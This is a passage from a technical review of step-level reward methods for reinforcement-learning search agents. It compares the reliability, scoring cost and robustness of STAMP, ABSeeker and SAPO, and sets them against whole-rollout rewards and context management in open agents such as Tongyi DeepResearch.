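| SSPO | A program checked that each evidence page existed and had the stated title | About 5% more time per training step |

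STAMP's judge has a fairly easy task, since it only decides whether a page supports a known fact. CriticSearch's judge, which has to decide whether a search was useful, agreed with people less often. Still, when Xu and colleagues replaced STAMP's judge with word matching, BrowseComp accuracy fell to 15.6%, well below GRPO. Their human check of the judge used rollouts from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the judge stayed accurate as the agent changed.

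ABSeeker has the weakest check and probably requires the most scoring. Its 1,000 reinforcement-learning questions, with eight rollouts of up to 200 steps each, could require 1.6 million scoring calls. The same model recovers the clues, scores the steps and grades the final answers, so one misinterpreted question could affect all three. Lu and colleagues also used 200 BrowseComp questions to monitor training. If they used those scores to choose settings or a checkpoint, the final BrowseComp result would be somewhat inflated.

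SAPO takes little compute to run but is sensitive to mistakes in its graphs. Deleting 10% of the entities lowered its BrowseComp-ZH score from 22.2% to 19.4%, just below GRPO's 19.7%, although Liu and colleagues call it stable under moderate corruption.

### Rewards used in large open search agents

Strong open agents have mostly been trained without step rewards. According to Lu and colleagues, developers of agents such as Tongyi DeepResearch, REDSearcher and OpenSeeker, all with about 30 billion parameters, relied mainly on signals for the whole rollout. Tongyi DeepResearch still scores 43.4% on BrowseComp, slightly above the best SAPO agent. Mind DeepResearch, from the carmaker Li Auto, is an exception that credits steps according to the relevant entities they cover.

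How an agent manages its context can matter more than how training assigns credit. When Lu and colleagues let ABSeeker discard its accumulated context and continue, up to five times per question, its BrowseComp score rose 18 points, from 37.3% to 55.3%. Replacing final-answer rewards with step scores in reinforcement learning added 3.8 points.
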